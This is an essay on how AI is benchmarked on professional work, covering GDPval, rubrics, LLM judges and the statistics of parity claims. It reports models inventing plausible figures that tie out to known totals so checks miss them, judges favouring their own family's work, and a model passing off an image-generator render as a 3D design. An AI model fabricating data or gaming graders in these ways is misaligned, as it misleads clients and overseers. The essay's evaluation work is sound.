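Unequal context or tools can make either people or models look worse than they are. Srivastava and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 17% less accurate without tools, on problems where a person would also want a computer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on the same science questions, depending on how the testing software was configured. The scaffold had a larger effect on agent tests. Knowledge of the workplace is harder to equalise in tests of professional work. Mantell and Stewart write that in Epoch AI's test of models on its own work, each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get.

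Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether a score is low for a professional. The best model on CEO Bench averaged 41.3 out of 100, and Weichsel concludes that department-level work is "nowhere near solved". But he gives no score for professionals working under the same conditions. He also acknowledges that the experts' own reference answers sometimes fail their rubrics (the lists of criteria that graders check), so perfect marks are clearly not the human standard.

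Judges need to know the field to notice a mistake that looks plausible, and blind grading keeps their opinions of AI out of the marks. One judge per deliverable is too few. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 people grading programming work with a shared rubric, in which agreement between graders was close to zero and individuals were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. In the UK's MRCP clinical examinations for doctors, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

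### Right once and right every time

A client who orders a report gets only one, so it doesn't help if the model would have done better on another attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this kind of reliability, though on much simpler tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The models answer without tools.

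Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Six correct answers give 1, five give 5/15 or one third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in the family's 24 answers has got 96% of them right, but its family score is only one third.

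The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their family scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models on a single try became much larger on the family score, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points instead of 6.6.

The drop would have been larger if mistakes had occurred at random. With a 97% chance of success on each try, 16 independent tries would all succeed only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. A user can catch some of the inconsistent mistakes by running a model twice and comparing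 the answers, but a model that gets a question wrong every time will often give the same wrong answer.

These results don't show that people are more reliable. Four people tried one question from each family, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and got 90.8% right. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the team had discarded questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody asked them to repeat a question or try its variants. If a person had a 91% chance of being right on each try, and their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. But people's mistakes may cluster too, so the real figure could be much higher. We don't yet know how reliable a model would have to be to match people.

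The questions also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. None of them involves a long piece of work, so they matter for professional tasks mainly because such tasks contain many small steps like these, such as reading a value off a chart or counting the rooms on a floor plan. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also cite research finding that agents' consistency from run to run improved more slowly than their accuracy. A benchmark of professional work could measure consistency directly by having the model do each task several times and reporting how often every version was acceptable, though experts would have to grade several times as much work.

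### Severe errors, effort and cost

Average scores hide the mistakes that make people stop trusting a colleague. In one CEO Bench task, the company had no monthly figures for its customers. One model invented a smooth monthly series that added up to the correct annual total, so checking the total would not have exposed it. Another model invented order-by-order amounts, with plausible identifiers, for an adjustment that the company recorded only by month. As Weichsel says, a busy executive might well accept either. A benchmark should therefore count the errors in both the models' and the professionals' work that would have caused serious harm if nobody had caught them.

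Measuring the rate of rare errors takes many tasks. If graders find no severe errors in n deliverables, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 220 deliverables, that is 1.4%, or about one in 70. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 deliverables with no severe errors.

Evaluators should disclose effort because a model's score depends on how long it reasons. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% at its highest effort setting and 74.3% at low effort. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored about 86% at either setting, so which model ranks higher depends on the setting the evaluator chooses. When a developer submits the best of ten attempts, the extra attempts and the time a person spends choosing between them also count as effort.

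An AI that matches a professional is useful in practice only if it is cheap enough to run. On CEO Bench, the average cost of a run ranged from $0.95 to $9.09 across models, and the more expensive models were not reliably better. Ghaderi (2026) found in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. None fully specified the software environment either, which makes it hard to explain why two teams get different scores from the same model. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in one pass, but it is fairly easy to judge whether a paper gives any cost.

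### How many comparisons would show parity?

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees an AI's deliverable and a professional's for the same task and says which is better. If the two are equally good and the judge must choose, the AI should win about half the time. The 95% margin of error around a win rate p from n independent comparisons is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

GDPval's published set has 220 tasks. With one comparison per task and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 220), or about 6.6 points. A result of 50% is therefore compatible with a true rate from 43% to 57%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes (1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.25, or about 385 comparisons.

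Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because judges comparing the same two deliverables tend to agree. If three judges grade each of the 220 tasks and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the 660 comparisons are equivalent to only 660 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 330 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 5.4 points.

The win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the AI's favour, so anyone who treats 50% as parity will announce it too early. If the AI wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties 20%, the two sides are equal, but the win-or-tie rate is 60%. Counting each tie as half a win puts parity back at 50%.

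A small test will nearly always find no significant difference, so that result alone doesn't establish parity, though people often announce parity because of it. If an AI wins 16 of 40 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 25% to 55%, which includes both parity and losing three times out of four.

A non-inferiority test deals with this problem by requiring evidence for the claim. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. Before seeing the results, the evaluator must decide how large a shortfall is acceptable. If the limit is 5 points below 50%, the AI's true win rate must be above 45%. The evaluator starts by assuming that the rate is 45% or lower, and rejects that assumption only if the whole 95% interval lies above 45%.

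With 220 comparisons, a result of 50% fails this test because the interval extends down to 43.4%. The AI would have to win about 52%. With 385 comparisons, 50% is right on the borderline, which means that an AI exactly as good as the professionals would pass only about half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

comparisons, where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to an 80% chance. An AI that won 49% of 784 comparisons would pass, although it lost slightly more often than it won.

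Choosing the 5-point limit requires a judgment about the work that can't be derived from statistics. For product descriptions, a larger shortfall might be fine if the AI is much cheaper. A hospital would want a smaller limit, but halving it to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of comparisons needed. If 784 comparisons were spread evenly over GDPval's 44 occupations, each would have about 18, which is too few to establish parity in any one of them.

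### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

Few readers have time to check all this themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information about the quality of benchmarks. Epoch rates a benchmark Verified or Flawed, or reports that it lacks the information to decide. Mantell and Stewart write that in a batch later that month, Epoch rated one benchmark Verified and three Flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. Half of that batch therefore came from makers who had not disclosed enough for an expert reviewer to reach a verdict.

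Such reviews reduce the conflict between keeping tasks secret and checking them only if benchmark makers will show the reviewer their private tasks. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* goes further and proposes that independent nonprofits audit every benchmark score a developer reports when it releases a model. AI companies, governments and donors would pay for the auditors jointly, so that no auditor depended on a single funder, and the companies would have no seats on the auditors' boards. Epoch is independent of the developers whose models it tests, but it also makes benchmarks, and after the errors in FrontierMath, those need an outside reviewer as much as any other maker's.

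## How is open-ended work graded, and how far can the grades be trusted?

No program can mark the board paper about the lease, so evaluators can ask experts to compare the AI's paper with a professional's, or have graders check it against a rubric. Because both methods take a lot of expert time, evaluators increasingly use a language model as the grader, called an LLM judge.

### Comparing two deliverables

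*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on pairwise comparison. An expert in the occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The experts don't work from a fixed list of criteria, so they can penalise a fault that nobody foresaw, such as a board paper that discloses the possible sale of a division.

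Experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict H as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

which averaged 70.8%. Two graders who each tossed a coin to pick the winner would average 50%. Averaging many comparisons removes much of this random disagreement.

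Graders can share biases, such as a liking for polish. *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of AI-written literature reviews, had experts compare pairs of long reviews. Their verdicts suggested that section titles and headings partly swayed them even when they were judging content. Experts also overlook mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

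Graders may also guess which deliverable came from the AI. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An experiment with literary writing shows how much such habits could affect grades. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred excerpts by trained writers to AI imitations 82.7% of the time, while lay readers did so 44% of the time. After the researchers trained the AI on particular authors' books, the experts preferred the human text about 38% of the time. The paper suggests that this training removed the clichés and awkward phrases by which experts had recognised AI writing. Experts grading professional reports can probably judge more than style, because reports contain facts they can check, such as the rent on a property.

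Pairwise comparison also doesn't measure whether either deliverable is usable. An expert can prefer one of two papers even when neither is good enough to give to a board.

### Marking against a rubric

A rubric sets a fixed standard. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, present a Google DeepMind test of 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, maps, scans and other visual material. For each task, an expert assembled the files, did the work, and then wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A second expert with the same job reviewed the task. The score is

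Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is 1 if the deliverable meets it and 0 if not.

Graders agree much more often about single criteria than about whole deliverables. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. When two more experts regraded some of the reports, agreement reached a kappa of 0.912. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. But experts can agree that a report meets a criterion even if the criterion is wrong. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria that experts had written for ProfBench.

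Many criteria cover the easy parts of a task, such as using the right headings and file format. To measure how much these raise scores, Singh and colleagues set aside 6,396 of their 14,284 criteria because four earlier models had each passed them in at least two of three runs. Four newer models scored over 95% on these criteria but 50% to 57% on the rest. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.3% overall and 56.6% on the harder criteria.

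Other flaws are harder to spot. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes duplicate criteria, which count the same requirement twice, and criteria that reward a surface feature such as a keyword, a heading or length. If a rubric for the board paper gave a point for mentioning a break clause, a paper that described the clause incorrectly would earn it too. Length alone seems to help only a little on ProfBench. GPT-5's score rose by 1.1 points when it wrote about a third more and fell by 3 points when it wrote about a third less.

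### Why a rubric score is not a share of work automated

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but the share of its deliverables that meet all 20 is only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. With 150 criteria, it would be about one deliverable in 2,200.

Real mistakes are not independent, so we can infer very little about the share of flawless work from the average alone. The average is 95% if every deliverable misses exactly one of the 20 criteria and none is flawless, but also if one deliverable in 20 fails every criterion and the other 95% are flawless.

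Evaluators could report the share of deliverables that meet every criterion. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of questions about spreadsheets, passes an attempt only if it meets them all. This standard can be too strict, because a client may accept a report with a misplaced logo. It also magnifies grading mistakes. Singh and colleagues' automated judge wrongly fails about 2.1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets. Their rubrics average 71 criteria, so if those mistakes were independent, a perfect deliverable would get full marks only about 22% of the time (0.979⁷¹). For this reason, they don't report the share of deliverables that meet every criterion.

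A better approach is to ask professionals what they would do with the work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks that junior investment bankers do, each with a rubric of about 150 criteria. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, met slightly more than half of the criteria. Bankers also rated AI deliverables without using the rubric, and said that none could go to a senior colleague as it was. Lau and colleagues then found the rubric score that best separated work needing at most light edits from the rest. 16% of GPT-5.4's deliverables reached that score, and only 2% met every criterion that bankers considered critical.

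Even when criteria are weighted, a deliverable can fail a critical one and still score high. A critical criterion in this rubric counts for 10 points and a minor one for 3. If there are 150 criteria with an average weight of 4, a deliverable that fails only one critical criterion loses 10 of 600 points and still scores above 98%. Lau and colleagues warn that even deliverables scoring above 95 can be unfit for a client.

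### Language models as judges

The simplest LLM judge receives a report and one criterion, and answers yes or no. This doesn't work for a spreadsheet or a slide deck, where the judge may need to check both the formulas and the layout. Singh and colleagues therefore use an agent that can run code on the files and view the pages as images. The agent isn't given the material the original task was based on, so each criterion has to state the correct value. When a judge compares two deliverables, evaluators often run it twice and swap their order, because the order can affect its choice.

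GDPval's automated grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. That figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was unlikely to grade reliably. Some needed internet access, which the grader lacked, or programming languages it could not run. It also had trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

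In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges. They gave the models 2,458 outputs, each with one criterion to check, and compared the verdicts with carefully settled human labels. Each judge's score is the average of its accuracy on criteria that the output met and its accuracy on criteria that the output failed. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7% and human annotators 94.5%. On records of programming agents at work, which were about seven times as long, the best judge scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. A common mistake was to treat partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. The researchers had already removed subjective or ambiguous criteria, so the results show only that judges do well when there is a clear answer.

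LLM judges are especially poor at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that they often overlooked omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers changed what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it cast and how the prompt was worded, and then had a program rewrite the prompt. Each change made the judge more or less strict, but none made it reliable at detecting omissions in a single note. The physicians in the planted-error experiment also missed omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors.

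### Favouring their own family

Models acting as judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. Since a model's own answer might be the best, the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced it.

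*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found the same tendency where a program could establish the right verdict. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. A plausible explanation is that a model that misses a bug when writing code will miss it again when checking. Many judges also favoured other models from their own family. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, although several judges showed no such bias there. The bias was generally worse when judges compared two answers than when they used rubrics.

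One remedy is to use a panel of models from different companies as judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced the bias but did not remove it. Panels can help because different models make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared three leading judges and found that only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped on average. Asking the same judge three to five times also helps a little, but it doesn't remove the errors that judge makes consistently.

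ProfBench instead chose a judge partly for its fairness. Experts graded reports by three models, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. For each model, ProfBench calculated how far a judge's average verdict was above or below the experts'. The bias index is the highest of these three figures minus the lowest. For example, the small judge GPT-4.1-nano scored o3's reports 14.5 points too low and Grok 4's 0.7 points too low, so its index is 13.8.

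Wang and colleagues calculated each judge's overall score by subtracting the bias index from a measure of its accuracy. More reasoning usually made judges more accurate but also more biased, often in favour of o3. They therefore had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reason at length only about physics, chemistry and style, and briefly about everything else. Its bias index was 0.5, compared with 3.0 when it always reasoned at length. It matched the 78.2% overall score of the best proprietary judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost $0.70 instead of $41.46. Its scores for the three models were within 1.3 points of the experts'.

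This result is good but somewhat overstated, because the team used results on the same data to decide when to use more reasoning. The index also measures only unequal treatment. A judge that scored all three models 10 points too high would still get a perfect index of 0. Its scores would be fine for ranking the models but not for measuring how good their work is.

### A judge that overrated newer models

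A judge can go wrong in this way when models improve. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described an attempt to automate the grading of the Remote Labor Index, in which people decide whether an AI's freelance work is at least as good as a professional's. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human graders' 3.3%. They then ran it on two models whose work it had not graded before.

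| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 deliverables it passed and more than half of the Opus 4.8 ones were not good enough. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order). But its grades showed almost none of the difference that people found between the two new models.

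The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's limited ability to use professional software. One project asked for photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would normally produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen, untextured block. A grader can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. Current agents, including the judge, are weakest at that kind of work.

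The tuning method probably contributed as well. It matched the judge's total number of acceptances to people's, so the judge could accept different projects than people did. A judge that accepts whatever looks finished can match a 3% acceptance rate as long as few deliverables look finished. Once models learn to make their work look finished, that judge's acceptance rate will rise faster than the quality of the work.

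### Have newer judges closed the gap?

AI judges nearly match human graders when the criteria are clear. Singh and colleagues (November 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as their judge and checked it against three experts' grades for each of 50 deliverables from leading models. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, compared AI judges with two human reviewers on 852 verdicts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared overall scores for answers to business cases and counted two scores as close if they were within ten points of each other.

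| Test | What the graders decide | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which deliverable is better | 65.7% agree | 70.8% agree |
| BankerToolBench | Whether a criterion is met | 88.2% agree | 84.6% agree |
| SLR-Eval | Whether a criterion is met | 89.9% agree | 89.6% agree |
| MKA | Whether a criterion is met | 96.2% agree | 99.8% agree |
| Business cases | A score for the whole answer | 40% are close | 46.7% are close |

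Agreement rates for different tests aren't comparable, since a precise criterion is easier to agree on than a preference. Within each test, the judges' agreement rates are close to people's or slightly higher. But people's disagreements partly cancel out over many grades, while a judge's mistakes may all go in the same direction. On average, the judge for the business cases gave scores 6.4 points higher than the human graders did.

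The MKA judge's errors have only a small effect on average scores. It wrongly passes 7.1% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 2.1% of met ones. At those rates, a model that met 60% of the criteria would score about 61.6% (0.6 × 97.9% + 0.4 × 7.1%). Singh and colleagues chose a judge from outside Google to avoid favouring Gemini. They saw no sign that the judge favoured OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra came last, but Astra might have scored even lower with another judge.

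None of this shows that a judge can decide whether a client should accept a whole deliverable. MKA's criteria specify facts, values and formats, which is why the experts almost never disagreed. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, covers work that requires more judgment. The highest and lowest marks its human reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's average mark was almost identical to theirs. But when the researchers compared a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini with a single expert's marks, it passed their test for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people and failed on solutions written by AI. The reviewer sample was small, but the result resembles the Center for AI Safety's. Evaluators of AI's work therefore have to check the judge against people on that work, and repeat the check when new models arrive.

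## Do experts prefer AI's work to that of other professionals?

On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, the best model's win-or-tie rate against professionals rose from 47.6% in September 2025 to 84.9% in April 2026. Human experts graded the September results and preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. The April results suggest that experts would now usually prefer the AI's work, at least when someone has already defined the task and gathered the files.

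### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using task lists from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

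GDPval covers 44 occupations with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, as well as concierges, order clerks and private detectives. GDPval includes only the part of each job that people can do at a computer. A nurse's tasks might include writing a care plan, but not caring for the patient.

The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, and averaged 14. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the writer's own deliverable, which the AI's work is compared with. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must produce a PDF guide to booking accommodation for new and prospective members. The writer tells the model which document has the steps and which has the screenshots.

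The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them and used the same 220 for its first comparisons. The median published task takes a professional about five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours. About a third of the tasks need no reference files.

Each model attempted every published task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's work, without labels to show which was which. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, but they are not independent, because they involve only 220 tasks. The professionals also wrote the requests themselves, which gave them an advantage over anyone else, such as a freelancer, who might misread them.

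### The first results

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate of the seven models, at 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 38.8% at high reasoning effort, roughly three times GPT-4o's rate. In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the professionals in "just over half" of the tasks, but they later corrected this to "just under half".

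The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models came close to the professionals, while in some other sectors every model did badly.

Win rates also varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suspects that a neat layout impresses graders even when the content is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which could also explain the gap.

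The GDPval paper also reports an experiment that shows how much presentation can matter. A longer prompt told GPT-5 to check its work for mistakes, convert every page to an image and look for layout faults. The share of cases in which GPT-5 inspected its deliverables this way rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, though some of that may have come from correcting the content. The graders were right to penalise the black squares, since an employer would object to them too. But this means a model can raise its GDPval score by learning to format documents, without getting better at deciding what to put in them.

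### What if ties count as half?

The win-or-tie rate flatters the AI, because it counts every tie in the AI's favour. If r is that rate and T is the share of comparisons that end in a tie, counting each tie as half a win gives a score of

r − T/2

Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work (r = 47.6%). With a tie counted as half a win, its score would be 47.6% if there were no ties and 23.8% if all of these were ties. If a tenth of all comparisons were ties, it would have won 37.6% and its score would be 42.6%. The professionals score higher whatever the share of ties, because the experts preferred their work in the other 52.4% of comparisons.

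Patwardhan and colleagues treated a win-or-tie rate of 50% as the "parity line" on a poster for a 2026 conference, but a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. OpenAI's public leaderboard reports both the win-or-tie rate and the share of outright wins, and Epoch AI charts outright wins by default. Counting only outright wins has the opposite fault, because any ties would put an equally good model below 50%.

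### The later claims

On the same poster, Patwardhan and colleagues claimed that the newest models "match or exceed expert-level deliverable quality", and reported that the best one won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gives higher figures. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that a fifth of all comparisons are ties.

| Model | Wins or ties | Losses | Score with ties counted as half |
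|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (September 2025) | 47.6% | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Nearly 70% of GPT-5.5's comparisons would have to be ties for it to be only level with the professionals, so its lead is very unlikely to depend on how OpenAI counts ties.

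Who did the grading matters more. Human experts graded the first results, and Epoch AI describes the same method for the scores on OpenAI's leaderboard. OpenAI gives the rates in its April table without saying who the graders were. It probably used experts again, since it has said that its automated grader is not a full substitute for them. If it used the automated grader, its own models' scores would be less trustworthy, because that grader agreed less well with experts when judging work by strong OpenAI models.

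OpenAI published no new GDPval scores with its next two major launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, instead reports results from GDPval-AA, a variant run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists neither test among its results for professional work. The April figures therefore do not directly measure the models OpenAI has released since.

### Artificial Analysis's version

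For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis runs models on the 220 published tasks and has a language model judge the deliverables. It converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A model that leads another by D points should win a share of their comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which implies that it would win about 70% of the time. In OpenAI's July table, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by only 12 points, which implies a win rate of about 52%.

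These ratings compare models with one another, so a model could rank first and still lose to most professionals. Ratings from different versions of the test also can't be compared directly. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. The July table, which uses a second version of the test, rates them at about 1,600 and 1,494. Both ratings fell by nearly 300 points, while the gap between the models only narrowed from 121 points to about 106.

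### How bad were the losing deliverables?

A model can lose a comparison because its work is slightly weaker or because it is dangerously wrong. To find out how often each happened, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables.

| Rating | Share of GPT-5's losses |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
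| Bad: not fit for use, but not dangerous | About 26% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's work | About 48% |
| Better than the professional's work, contrary to the first expert's verdict | About 23% |

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the rated losses were typical of its losses, about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic (0.61 × 0.03), and about 18% were either catastrophic or unfit for use. The true rates could be higher, because the experts didn't rate the deliverables that won or tied.

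The experts also did not rate the professionals' deliverables in this way, so GDPval has no figure for how often professionals make catastrophic mistakes. A nurse or an accountant with 14 years' experience presumably makes one in fewer than one task in 55. If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were also catastrophic, about 0.5% of its deliverables would be, or one in 220. That is only a guess, because the mistakes in a stronger model's work may be more or less serious than GPT-5's.

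Patwardhan and colleagues also had a model sort the reasons that experts gave for their verdicts. GPT-5's most common faults were missing content, in 5.4% of all samples, and broken formatting, in 5.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of samples. Experts mentioned factual errors in only 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, but they may have missed many others or not thought them worth mentioning. All of GPT-5's listed faults together cover at most 18% of its samples, far fewer than it lost. In most of its other losses, the expert may simply have thought that the professional had done a better job.

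### What happened when the requests said less

One GDPval experiment bears directly on messy work. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests, and that it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Some of its success on the ordinary version must therefore have depended on the person who wrote the request. (Vagueness does not always hurt, since in METR's document-search experiment an older model did better with vaguer instructions.)

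The researchers used an earlier version of the published tasks, so the results aren't comparable with GPT-5's 38.8%. GPT-5 was also at a disadvantage because it had only the short requests, while the professionals had written the original requests and knew everything that the researchers had removed. Another professional would probably also have done worse with a short request, but the researchers didn't measure this, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's difficulty was specific to AI.

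Even the short requests were much tidier than the invented board paper about the warehouse lease. The model still received the right files, usually only a few, without hundreds of irrelevant emails mixed in. In its announcement, OpenAI says users can trust GPT-5.5 with "a messy, multi-part task". That may be true, but the model's 84.9% on GDPval is poor evidence for it, because the same announcement describes GDPval's tasks as well-specified.

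### How much time would it save?

OpenAI calculated that models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. As the company acknowledges, this counts only the time and cost of running the model. Somebody still has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time when a professional tries the model once, checks its work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough:

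M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's running time, R is the time for checking, H is the time the professional would need to do the task alone, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 0.39, so the total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, the professional would have lost time. If w rises to GPT-5.5's 0.849 and the other numbers stay the same, the total falls to about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, unless people learned to check it more quickly or stopped checking.

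The formula leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the checker misses, which could outweigh the savings from many tasks. It also leaves out the time managers spend checking people's work, which biases it against the AI.

### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Critics object that professionals seldom receive tasks as complete as those in GDPval. OpenAI can partly answer them, since the graders considered 89% of the requests well-specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as requests in real work. But OpenAI left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Even if every GDPval request is realistic, the benchmark doesn't cover half the job of somebody who spends half the week on such tasks.

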